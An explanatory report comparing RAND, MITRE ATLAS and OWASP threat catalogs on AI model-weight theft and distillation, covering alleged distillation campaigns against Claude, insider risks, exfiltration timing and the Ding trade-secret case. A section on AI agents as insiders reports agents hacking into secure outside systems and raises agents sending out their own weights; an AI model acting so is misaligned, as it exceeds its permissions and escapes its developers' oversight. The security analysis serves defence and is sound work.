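DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, and MiniMax for about four-fifths. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, this is some of the stronger evidence that MiniMax wanted Claude's latest capabilities.

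The 16 million exchanges fit distillation much better than weight recovery. Even if every output token carried the theoretical maximum of 16.6 bits, each exchange would have needed about 30,000 tokens for the total to reach a terabyte.

The exchanges average roughly 700 per account, so a query limit on each account would have to be very low to interfere with them. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it alleges that the companies got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt that all target the same narrow skill.

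The legal accusation is narrower than the word "theft" suggests. Anthropic's statement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic has the logs and is well placed to know who used its service, but it gave its technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities rather than publishing them. It also uses the case to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Its best outside support comes from unnamed industry partners, who in some cases saw the same actors behaving the same way on their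 own platforms. Mahmood adds that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies. Accusations from several companies with separate logs are more convincing than an accusation from one, but these companies share a commercial interest in making them. Endorsements from officials in Washington add evidence only if the officials had their own information.

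## What an attacker can take from the developer's systems and staff

The developer's systems store the weights as files, and an attacker who copies them has the whole model without having to infer anything from its answers. The attacker must first reach a machine or person with read access to the files, then move an unusually large amount of data out of the company.

### Where the weights are

RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. It doesn't discuss who can read the weights in each, but readers can mostly infer this from the work done there.

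| Environment | Software that reads the weights | People who may be able to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training program, which also rewrites them at every step | Engineers who run the computing cluster and its storage |
| Research on trained models | Programs for fine-tuning, testing and analysis | Researchers and the administrators of their servers |
| Internal deployment | The program that answers employees' requests | Operators of the service |
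| Public API | Similar programs on many more machines, and tools for customer fine-tuning | Operators, and possibly the cloud provider's staff |
| On-premises deployment | Programs on another organisation's machines | That organisation's administrators |

Training probably leaves the most copies of the weights. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

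The research environment probably needs the least restricted access to the weights, because researchers may want to change or study them directly. RAND is referring mainly to research on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, and excludes experiments on smaller ones.

Employees and customers who only want answers from the model don't need to read its weights, whether they use the internal service or the public API. RAND also counts customer fine-tuning as part of the public API. For fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the service trains a modified version of the model on them, so some of the machines behind the API write weights as well as read them.

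In an on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model. The developer can check that organisation's security before handing over the files, but does not control the building or the administrators afterwards.

Encrypting the stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk. It does less to protect them on a machine running the model, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to use them. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let a malicious program read private data in the memory of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. RAND notes that this data might include weights.

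### Ways around the main store

A company can guard its main store of weights well and still lose them through a copy that nobody is watching. The copy may be deliberate, such as a backup or a research team's local version, or left over, such as an old checkpoint or a copy that a researcher meant to delete. Attackers exploited Uber's backups, which held user data in a less secure system outside production.

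Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting into the main store and a 5 percent chance of getting at each of ten stray copies, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 41 percent.

In this invented example, making the main store ten times safer lowers the total only to 40 percent, while deleting five of the stray copies lowers it to 23 percent. The same pattern holds whenever stray copies are numerous and much easier to reach than the store. At SL2, RAND therefore asks the developer either to block copies that break its storage rules or to search the network for them regularly.

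Attackers may also get around a developer's defences through emergency access. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of encryption and access control, a few people may have "break glass" access to sensitive information, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. These people may work in operations, legal departments or law enforcement, and need the access for emergencies or to comply with the law. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses many defences at once, and because some of the departments involved know little about technology, which may make their staff easier to trick.

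At SL5, RAND would close this route with an irrecoverable key policy, under which nobody has an alternative way to retrieve a key. The developer could therefore lock itself out of its own weights.

The software that runs and manages models is a third weak point. RAND attributes its poor security to rapid development and reliance on unaudited components. RAND's examples include flaws that let an attacker run code in TorchServe, a program for serving models, and in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In January 2024 alone, researchers found four critical flaws in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects. These cases are old, and a frontier developer may have patched the software or never used it. But any program that runs a model needs permission to read the weights, so an attacker who takes over the program can read them without breaking into the main store.

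RAND concludes that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Strengthening the main weight store is still worthwhile, but beyond a certain point the developer gains more by finding stray copies, removing emergency access and securing the software around the model.

### How long a copy takes

Once an attacker can read the weights, the time to send them out depends on their size and the speed of the connection. If the file has *W* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits per second, the transfer takes

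*t* = 8*W*/*r* seconds.

A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Transferring it takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabyte per second, which is 125 times slower, the transfer takes a million seconds, about 11.6 days.

| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
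| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 290 days |

The last column is for a thief who shrinks 16-bit weights to 4 bits each before sending them. This makes the theft four times faster but loses some of the model's quality, and the thief has to do the conversion inside the developer's network.

Weight-theft catalogs propose limits on outgoing data because a slower transfer gives the developer more time to notice the theft. If a security team reviews unusual traffic once a week, a thief with a gigabit connection can finish long before the next review. A thief limited to a megabyte per second would have to get past at least one review, and possibly two.

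A limit on outgoing data disrupts some of the five environments more than others. Researchers on a closed cluster may need to send out little more than charts and test results, so a strict limit might hardly affect them. A busy public API needs a much looser limit because it sends out so much text. In an on-premises deployment, the developer deliberately sends out the whole weight file, so a limit at its own network boundary can't protect the customer's copy.

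A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. At 500 megabytes per second, copying a terabyte takes about 33 minutes. RAND's SL5 therefore includes data transfer rules strict enough to stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

Their large size also helps protect weights against side-channel attacks. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a computer's electrical signals or sounds, but an encryption key is far smaller. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes to leak, while a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. An attacker would still need the encrypted file, so stealing the key is most useful to someone who already has a backup or a discarded disk.

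Disconnecting a network from the internet may not stop all outgoing data. One of RAND's experts reported that networks for secret and top-secret material, which are supposed to be isolated, had about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. A short connection might not be enough to steal a terabyte, but it could be enough to send a key or receive new instructions.

### Reaching the weights through people

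RAND has five vectors for human intelligence, the use of people rather than technical methods to get at information.

"Bribes and cooperation" covers employees who help for money, as a favour or because they believe in a cause. For example, Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he had spied purely for money. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who worked in American intelligence, through her opposition to American policy in Central America. Some helpers don't realise they are doing anything wrong. RAND gives the example of an employee who accepts payment to try out a "great new demo product".

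An attacker can extort an employee by threatening them or their family. The attacker can also create leverage by getting the employee to copy one apparently harmless file, then threatening to report the copying unless the employee copies more.

In candidate placement, an attacker trains someone to become a strong applicant for a sensitive job. This takes longer than bribing an existing employee, but many companies look for similar qualifications, so a state can prepare people before it chooses which company to infiltrate.

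The other two vectors work through the organisation. In organisational leverage, an investor or partner uses its influence to get access, perhaps by promoting a collaboration that requires the developer to use its software. The developer may not realise what the collaboration is for. In organisationally approved access, some or all of the developer's executives knowingly agree to provide access, often in secret. RAND's example is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI used with court authorisation, so this vector can include legal access.

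These examples show that spies recruit people with valuable access, which makes similar attempts on AI companies plausible. But none of the examples involves model weights, and they don't show how often such attempts occur or succeed.

RAND points out that recruiting an employee is less risky than many people assume, because the attacker can use a false identity. The attacker might tell someone who believes AI is advancing too quickly that a copy of the weights will help slow it down, or tell someone who wants more openness that the files are for publication. An employee who would never knowingly help a foreign state might therefore do so by mistake.

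Screening by nationality would not catch an employee like Hanssen or Montes, who were both American citizens. *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* (盧, 2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times, reports that Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent a letter asking nine American AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of those could access model weights. The senators also asked about background checks and the monitoring of privileged access, which apply to employees of any nationality.

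Insider risk extends beyond these five vectors. RAND attributes a large part of it to people who mean no harm but make mistakes, such as misconfiguring a system or leaving a password where someone can find it. The experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it.

SL2 leaves out insider threats. Its access rules allow the whole relevant development team to access sensitive assets, including the weights. SL3 covers insiders, partly by giving fewer people access and limiting what they can do. It also has an outside team test for insider threats and has the company tell employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights. Knowing this may deter some employees, but it may also make a determined thief more careful.

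### AI agents as insiders

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard counts the developer's own AI models as possible insiders, whereas RAND's human-intelligence vectors are about people.

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents hacked into secure outside systems, and that Meta and Google have observed similar behaviour. The report doesn't say that any agent stole its own weights, but Grassley and Banks asked the companies whether they had a way to tell the government if a model or agent tried to send out its own weights.

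An AI agent could get at the weights in much the same way as an employee. If its account on the research cluster can read the weight files, an outsider might trick it into sending them out. Some of RAND's measures against human insiders should also work against agents, especially restricted interfaces, output limits and approval by several people. Background checks and protection against extortion have no obvious equivalent for software.

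### The leaks and thefts on record

The clearest public cases of lost weights are leaks. In 2024, RAND counted one permanent leak of a leading model, or two including a debatable case. It cites a March 2023 article about Meta's LLaMA and a January 2024 article in which the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak. That passage doesn't explain how the files got out or why the second case is debatable. The leaks show that developers can lose control of their weights, but they are not evidence that a foreign state broke into a frontier developer.

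The best documented theft by an AI company's employee involved secrets other than model weights. Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the stolen material covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a networking component, and software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The files could have helped a competitor build a system for training models, but would not have let the competitor run Google's models.

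Prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, and in a later indictment they alleged that there were more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer. He had also founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used his Google badge while he was there promoting the company, so that he appeared to be working from the office.

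The case is relevant to weight theft because the uploads continued for so long. A terabyte spread evenly over the same 346 days would come to about 2.9 gigabytes a day. An employee who could read the weight files could therefore take a large model slowly, if the company didn't notice the uploads. The model might be out of date by the time the last part arrived.

Ding's case doesn't fit neatly into RAND's five vectors. According to Mint, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer several months after he had begun moving files. This suggests that he may have acted on his own initiative. If so, training employees to recognise recruiters would not have stopped him, though monitoring uploads to personal accounts might have.

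In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related charges of economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On August 20, the judge threw out the economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

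The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets remained. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge said the usual range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him. The sanctions are a government decision and don't restore the espionage convictions.

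### What the missing cases can show

This reporting, which runs to October 2026, includes no confirmed case of a spy, a criminal group or an employee stealing a closed frontier model's weights. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known but does not list them.

The absence of known cases is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. Someone who posts weights online reveals the theft publicly, and a criminal who demands a ransom reveals it to the victim. A state that wants to study a model or run it privately has good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer may not notice it, because copying leaves the original file in place.

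Suppose someone initially gives a 20 percent chance that a certain kind of theft has happened. If *q* is the chance that such a theft would have become public by now, then hearing of none should lower the estimate to

0.2(1 − *q*) / (0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8).

If the thief posts the weights online, *q* might be 0.9, and the estimate falls to about 2 percent. If a state steals them secretly, *q* might be only 0.1, and the estimate barely changes, to about 18 percent. Both values are guesses, but a low *q* is plausible for states because many of their attacks never become public. RAND adds that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years.

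The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges provide some indirect evidence about whether Claude's weights have been stolen. A company that had the weights would have had much less reason to collect millions of answers through fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic identified the companies correctly, they probably didn't have the weights of the versions they were querying. This inference doesn't extend to other companies or to intelligence services, which might not share a stolen model with industry.

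Developers may know of theft attempts they haven't disclosed. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to model weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Full answers would give a better count of failed and detected attempts but would omit any theft the companies had missed.

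## Matching the entries of the lists against one another

The table shows which of RAND's nine categories have a matching entry in ATLAS and in each of two editions of OWASP's list for language models.

- "Own entry" means that at least one technique, risk or example describes how to carry out one of RAND's vectors in that category, without giving the number of a counterpart in another catalog.
- "Reference" means that every matching entry gives such a number, which in practice is an ATT&CK number.
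- "No entry" means that nothing matches. A mention in a definition doesn't count, and neither does a countermeasure without an attack.

A question mark means another reader could reasonably fill in the cell differently. OWASP kept all ten categories in its new edition, so where summaries of that edition lack detail, the 2026 column relies on the 2025 text.

| RAND category | ATLAS 2026.07 | OWASP LLM list, 2023 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 |
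|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Reference | Own entry? | No entry |
| Compromising existing credentials | Own entry | No entry? | No entry? |
| Undermining the access control system | Reference? | No entry | No entry |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Own entry | Own entry | No entry |
| AI-specific vectors | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry? |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | No entry? | No entry? | No entry? |
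| Unauthorised physical access to systems | No entry | No entry? | No entry |
| Supply chain attacks | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Human intelligence | No entry? | Own entry? | No entry |

If references count as coverage, ATLAS covers six of the nine categories, OWASP's 2023 list covers five, and its current list, from 2026, covers two. Depending on how a reader settles the doubtful cells, the count ranges from five to eight for ATLAS, three to eight for the 2023 list, and one to four for the 2026 list, which has three such cells. ATLAS therefore covers more categories than the 2026 list on any reading, but it may or may not cover more than the 2023 list.

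### The doubtful cells

In ATLAS, Exploitation for Defense Evasion covers attackers who use a software flaw to get past a security feature. This matches RAND's vector for code vulnerabilities in the access control system, but nothing in ATLAS resembles another vector in that RAND category, a deliberate backdoor in an encryption algorithm. The ATLAS entry's ATT&CK reference may also be unreliable, because MITRE gives the same number, T1211, for Exploitation for Credential Access.

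ATLAS has no technique for bribery, threats or planted job applicants. Its closest entry to human intelligence is Impersonation, in which an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades someone to act for them. This overlaps with RAND's vector for bribes and cooperation, which includes people who help without realising it. But RAND lists social engineering under credentials, which is a better match for Impersonation.

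The doubt about nontrivial access comes from a single phrase in MITRE's entry on stealing session cookies, which includes network traffic among the places where an attacker might find the cookies. An attacker could get that traffic from a wiretap, but the entry doesn't describe one.

OWASP's 2023 example of a break-in is hard to match to a single RAND category because it is broad. An attacker "exploits a vulnerability in a company's infrastructure" through badly configured network or application security. The vulnerability fits RAND's category for unauthorised code, and the bad configuration fits the category for bypassing the main security system. A generous reading could also include stolen passwords, although OWASP doesn't mention them there.

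Two more cells depend on whether a name alone counts as a match. OWASP named physical theft in its definition but gave no example of it, and its "side-channel attack" doesn't resemble RAND's, which relies on signals leaking from a computer. Matching by name would change both cells to "own entry".

The disgruntled employee in OWASP's 2023 list matches RAND's human intelligence category only if someone recruited them, and OWASP doesn't say whether anyone did. RAND notes that insider threats fall into many of its categories, so an insider who steals on their own initiative has no single row in the table.

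For the 2026 list, the credentials cell is doubtful because OWASP mentions stolen credentials as a way to run up a victim's bill. The cell for nontrivial access is also doubtful because OWASP kept its side-channel example in 2025, so matching by name would change that cell too. The cell for AI-specific vectors is based on the assumption that the 2025 examples of imitation are still in the text. The new appendix mapping OWASP's risks to ATLAS and ATT&CK doesn't turn any cell into a reference, since it starts from the ten risks and a break-in at the model store isn't one of them.

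The marks show only that an entry exists, not that it is thorough. ATLAS is marked "own entry" for credentials partly because it has three techniques for collecting passwords and keys through AI agents: from an agent's configuration files, from the tools it can use, and from internal documents it can search. For an ordinary stolen password, ATLAS's Valid Accounts technique refers to ATT&CK. Such references can gain detail without any change to ATLAS when MITRE expands ATT&CK, as it did in version 20 by adding techniques that focus on AI or use it.

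ATLAS's main entry for direct theft, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, is not in the table. It covers the last stage of a theft, sending the files out, and none of RAND's 38 vectors is specifically about that stage. RAND deals with it mainly through countermeasures, such as limits on outgoing data.

### Attacks in ATLAS that RAND left out

Matching in the other direction leaves many ATLAS techniques without a counterpart.

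| ATLAS technique | What the attacker achieves | Counterpart in RAND's catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | A wrong answer, such as malware that a detector accepts | None |
| Training Data Poisoning | Errors or hidden behaviour in the victim's model | None |
| Infer Training Data Membership | Knowledge of whether a record was in the training data | None |
| Invert AI Model | A reconstruction of training data | None |
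| Extract LLM System Prompt | A copy of the instructions given to a language model | None |
| Denial of AI Service | A slow or unavailable service | None |
| Cost Harvesting | A higher bill for the victim | None |
| Embed Malware | Malicious code inside a model file | Intentional ML supply chain compromise |

The techniques marked "None" don't give the attacker any weights, which is why RAND left such attacks out. Some could still help a thief. According to MITRE, an attacker may use a deepfake to get into a system that recognises people by their face or voice. If that system controlled the door of a data centre, the attack would fit RAND's vector for evading physical access controls. RAND would classify it by the barrier the attacker got past, rather than by the model the attacker fooled, as ATLAS does.

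Poisoning is a less direct way to steal weights. MITRE describes attackers who alter training data after getting into a training pipeline. Someone with this access may already be able to read the checkpoints, and copying one would be simpler than training the model to misbehave.

Some membership inference methods need a "shadow model", which MITRE explains an attacker could get by imitating the target. The attacker studies how the shadow model responds to records from its own training data, then looks for the same signs in the target. RAND's catalog covers imitating the target, but not using the shadow model to learn about the target's training data.

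Other ATLAS techniques have no match because they belong to different stages of an attack. RAND describes its vectors as only part of a "cyber kill chain", the full set of actions in an offensive operation. ATLAS also covers steps a weight thief might take to prepare, such as scanning a company's network for AI tools, and to control a compromised machine, such as hiding commands in an AI service's normal traffic.

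### What "extraction" means in each list

ATLAS's "Extract AI Model" corresponds to RAND's "model distillation", not to RAND's "model extraction", which means recovering the weights. In its 2023 entry on theft, OWASP used "model extraction" in much the same sense as ATLAS.

| Document | Entry named after extracting a model | Entries for weight recovery | Entries for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
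| ATLAS | Extract AI Model | None | Extract AI Model; Train Proxy via Replication |
| OWASP LLM10, 2023 | Model extraction | None | Shadow model; model extraction; functional model replication |
| RAND, 2024 | Model extraction | Model extraction | Model distillation |

Each of the three documents has one matching entry by name, but the methods they cover differ. For weight recovery, the first two documents list no methods and the third lists one. For distillation, the counts are two, three and one. OWASP's definition also mentions extracted weights, but none of its examples explains how to calculate them from a model's answers.

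The mistake can also lead to the wrong defence. A developer who reads about Extract AI Model in ATLAS might look up "model extraction" in RAND's catalog. By RAND's rule, countermeasures for weight recovery start at SL4, so a developer aiming for SL3 might decide not to address the problem. But countermeasures for distillation already start at SL3, where RAND introduces limits on the number of inferences per set of credentials.

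A reader who goes from RAND to ATLAS could make the opposite error. MITRE gives Extract AI Model its highest maturity label, Realized. If the reader took that label as evidence about RAND's "model extraction", they would wrongly conclude that attackers had recovered a model's weights through queries.

RAND's 2026 catalog for algorithmic insights could also mislead readers who know the term "model extraction" from ATLAS. The catalog has no separate entry for distillation, but it still includes model extraction, which those readers would take to be an entry for imitation.

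A word search doesn't solve the problem. Searching ATLAS for "distillation" misses the entry for Extract AI Model, which doesn't use the word. The search does find AI Service Proxies, but it also finds two defensive uses. One is "defensive distillation", which MITRE lists among the ways to make a predictive model harder to fool. The other is a method for training a generative model to behave safely.

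"Shadow model" is ambiguous too. OWASP used the term for an imitation built from a model's answers, but it also described attackers using a stolen model "as a shadow model" to prepare further attacks. Anyone who uses the term in an incident report therefore needs to specify whether the attacker has the original weights.

### An engineer copies a checkpoint

Two invented incidents illustrate these differences. In the first, an engineer on a developer's training team has permission to read its checkpoints. Over 20 working days, he uploads a one-terabyte checkpoint to his personal cloud account, 50 gigabytes at a time. Nobody has recruited him, and he doesn't publish the files.

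| List | Closest entry | Details with no place in the entry | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AI Artifact Collection; Exfiltration via Cyber Means; AI Intellectual Property Theft | The thief was an employee; he used a personal account | Access controls on stored models; encryption |
| OWASP machine-learning draft | ML05: Model Theft | How he got access and how he removed the file | Encryption; access controls; monitoring |
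| OWASP LLM list, 2023 | LLM10, leak by a disgruntled employee | He kept the copy private; he uploaded it slowly | Least privilege; model registry; checks of access logs; approvals |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | None | The whole incident | Access controls kept under Unbounded Consumption |
| RAND, 2024 | No exact vector; attacker class OC3 | He acted without a recruiter | Restricted interfaces; approval by several people; insider threat programme |

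Valid Accounts does not belong in the ATLAS record, because MITRE defines the technique as obtaining and abusing the credentials of existing accounts, and the engineer used his own. Adding it would make the incident look like an intrusion with a stolen password. The company might then strengthen its login procedure, which the engineer would pass easily.

Encryption wouldn't stop him either if the system decrypts checkpoints for anyone with permission to read them. Logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models, another ATLAS countermeasure, wouldn't detect the theft because he never queried a model.

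OWASP's 2023 entry comes closest to describing the incident, but some of its remedies have gaps. OWASP recommended a central registry for models "used in production", which might not include a checkpoint from unfinished training. Its advice to check access logs is more useful, but a training engineer may read checkpoints every day, so the checkpoint store's logs could look normal. The upload is the unusual activity, and it would appear in the company's network records.

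RAND's catalog describes this kind of attacker better than it describes the theft. OC3 includes disgruntled employees, but the five human-intelligence vectors mostly cover cases where someone else wants the weights and works through the employee or the organisation. The vector for additional, less secure copies fits better once the engineer has uploaded the file to his personal account, because a second thief could then break into that account.

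RAND nevertheless leads to the strongest countermeasures. At SL3, the engineer could still train the model through an interface that didn't let him download the checkpoint, and sensitive actions would need approval from several people. These measures would work even if nobody knew his motive or noticed the upload.

### A rival distils the model

In the second incident, a rival opens 5,000 customer accounts and sends 400 prompts a day from each. After ten days it has 20 million answers, which it uses to train its own model.

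| List | Closest entry | Details with no place in the entry | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Establish Accounts; AI Model Inference API Access; Extract AI Model; AI Intellectual Property Theft | The scale of the campaign; the quality of the imitation | Query limits; identity checks; monitoring for linked accounts |
| OWASP machine-learning draft | None, because the rival never gets the parameters | The whole incident | Monitoring, listed for a different kind of theft |
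| OWASP LLM list, 2023 | LLM10, imitation from collected answers | The use of many accounts | Rate limits; detection of extraction; watermarking |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Unbounded Consumption, if the 2025 examples remain | The rival paid the normal price | Rate limits; spending caps |
| RAND, 2024 | Model distillation | The use of many accounts | Limits on inferences per set of credentials; detection of malicious inputs |

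RAND's entry identifies the attack correctly, but a limit on each set of credentials does little against 5,000 accounts. To stretch the campaign to 100 days, the developer would have to limit each account to

20,000,000 / (5,000 × 100) = 40 prompts a day.

Many honest customers would probably notice such a low limit.

ATLAS leads to better advice in this case. MITRE recommends limits by user, API key, tenant or device. Suppose the 5,000 accounts run on only 50 devices. A limit of 2,000 prompts a day per device would allow the rival 100,000 prompts a day, so it would need 200 days instead of ten. An ordinary customer with one device could still send 2,000 a day. The rival could use more devices or disguise them, but that would raise its costs and might give the developer more patterns to look for.

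The 2026 OWASP remedies address a different problem. A spending cap protects an account holder from an unexpected bill, but the rival is spending the money deliberately and can stay below the cap on every account.

### RAND's table of controls

In one table, RAND links 19 controls for model weights to threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). It links 16 of the controls to both OWASP's "LLM10: Model Theft" and ML05, which RAND calls "Model Stealing Attack".

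| Type of control | Controls | Linked to LLM10 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and authorisation | 2 | 2 |
| Backup and recovery | 1 | 1 |
| Cryptographic protection | 3 | 3 |
| Data integrity and validation | 2 | 0 |
| Infrastructure security | 2 | 2 |
| Network security | 2 | 2 |
| Physical security | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy-preserving techniques | 1 | 1 |
| Storage security and isolation | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerability management | 2 | 1 |

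None of the 19 controls limits or monitors queries to the model. A company could put all of them in place, count 16 measures against LLM10, and still not stop the rival in the second incident. Three of OWASP's six examples in that entry are forms of distillation. The closest control is differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training record. It may protect training data, but it isn't designed to stop someone from imitating the model's general behaviour.

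RAND does call for query limits, which are part of SL3 in its 2024 catalog. The table covers only controls related to weights, but the link to LLM10 misleadingly suggests protection against every kind of theft in OWASP's entry.

The table is more useful against the engineer, though it is weaker than SL3. RAND recommends storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and restricting access by role and privilege. But the engineer's role already lets him read checkpoints. The 19 controls don't include approval by several people, an insider threat programme or a limit on outgoing data.

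OWASP's 2023 entry, LLM10, also has broader coverage in the table than in the comparison by category. RAND links the entry to guards, badges and surveillance, which implies that it covers physical theft. That is reasonable if a mention in the definition counts as coverage, and the doubtful cell for physical access would then change to "own entry".

Some of the links are hard to justify under any matching rule. RAND connects LLM10 to scanning systems for vulnerabilities but not to patching them, although exploiting an unpatched flaw is an obvious way to carry out the break-in that OWASP describes. Like ML05, RAND also lists backups as protection against theft, but its 2024 catalog counts additional copies of sensitive data as an attack vector.

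"Extraction" has another meaning in this table. RAND links six controls to BIML's "Model Extraction", including one that limits who can enter areas with sensitive data. Restricting entry would not prevent weight recovery through an API. In the explanations beside several controls, RAND uses "extraction" to mean taking weights out of the place where a company generates or stores them, which is direct theft.

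The threat numbers cause a further problem because OWASP reuses them in new editions. RAND gives the year for threats from OWASP's separate list for APIs, such as API8:2023, but writes LLM10 without one. A reader who looks up LLM10 in the 2025 edition finds Unbounded Consumption, which is sixth in the 2026 edition. Replacing LLM10 with Unbounded Consumption wouldn't fix the table, since most of the 16 controls have little to do with excessive use. ML05 remains a suitable label for direct theft, but it comes from a draft and doesn't cover distillation.

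## Why the two kinds of list have different centres

RAND explains part of the difference. It says ATT&CK and ATLAS both influenced how it arranged its attack vectors, but it chose its own structure because its goals were different and it wanted to spare readers outside the cybersecurity industry unnecessary terminology.

This explains RAND's choices, but not why MITRE and OWASP cover queries in detail. Five explanations are plausible, each based partly on what the publishers state and partly on inference.

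| Explanation | Stated by the publishers | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Whom each document is for | People who deploy models need advice about queries more than advice about guarding weights |
| Origin | ATLAS grew out of a matrix from 2020 | Early research on queries set the emphasis |
| Division of labour | MITRE relies on ATT&CK for ordinary intrusion | ATT&CK covers what ATLAS leaves out |
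| Harm | RAND's concern is national security as well as lost revenue | The harm determines which attackers and methods a list covers |
| Evidence | What each publisher accepts as proof of an attack | The rules favor attacks that researchers can demonstrate |

### Readers who hold weights and readers who don't

RAND wrote for information security teams at frontier developers and for the policymakers who deal with them. It left out models whose weights don't need guarding, such as those a developer has already published. Only a few companies hold the kind of weights it covered. Most organisations that use AI rent a frontier model through an API or run a smaller one, so they have no frontier weights to guard.

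OWASP's list for language models is for people who build applications with them. In 2025 OWASP dropped theft by break-in and by disgruntled employees from the list, a change that only partly fits this explanation. A business that rents its model loses little if someone distils it, because most of the loss falls on the model's developer. If OWASP had kept only the thefts that hurt such businesses, it would probably have dropped distillation too. OWASP said it grouped the attacks together because they depend on the same kind of vulnerability, which is unrelated to who reads the list.

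RAND provides a better test because it has also written for a wider audience. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is for developers, security experts and policy professionals who work with AI systems of any type. Its entry on copying a model, *Model Extraction*, is about queries. In its example, an attacker collects thousands of inputs and outputs from a language model whose API has no rate limits, then trains a copycat for a fraction of the original cost. The harms include lost revenue, a damaged reputation and trouble attracting staff or investors. The entry also describes the copy as a safe "training range" where attackers can look for weaknesses before they attack the original.

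When RAND wrote for general readers, its entry closely resembled MITRE's. It even used "model extraction" to mean distillation, unlike RAND's 2024 catalog.

RAND also rates the attack as easier in the guide than in its 2024 catalog. In the guide, it puts the difficulty at low to moderate and calls the attack relatively easy where there are no access controls or query limits. In the 2024 catalog, it gave distillation the lowest feasibility score for amateurs and lone professionals. Both ratings can be right, because the guide covers small classifiers as well as frontier models, and small classifiers are much easier to imitate.

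This comparison supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of readers, because the guide also has different authors, appeared two years later, and covers a wider subject. RAND notes in *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) that AI systems are open to attacks that traditional software isn't, because data and statistical learning shape how they behave. An author explaining these new attacks would probably describe queries in more detail than break-ins, whoever the readers were. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend controls for every phase from design to operation, so their guide is about more than queries.

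### The model behind an API

On October 22, 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, a table of attacks on machine learning (ML), with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. According to the matrix's repository, MITRE has since re-released it as ATLAS. In the current edition of ATLAS, MITRE gives the creation date as October 23, 2020, the day after the matrix came out.

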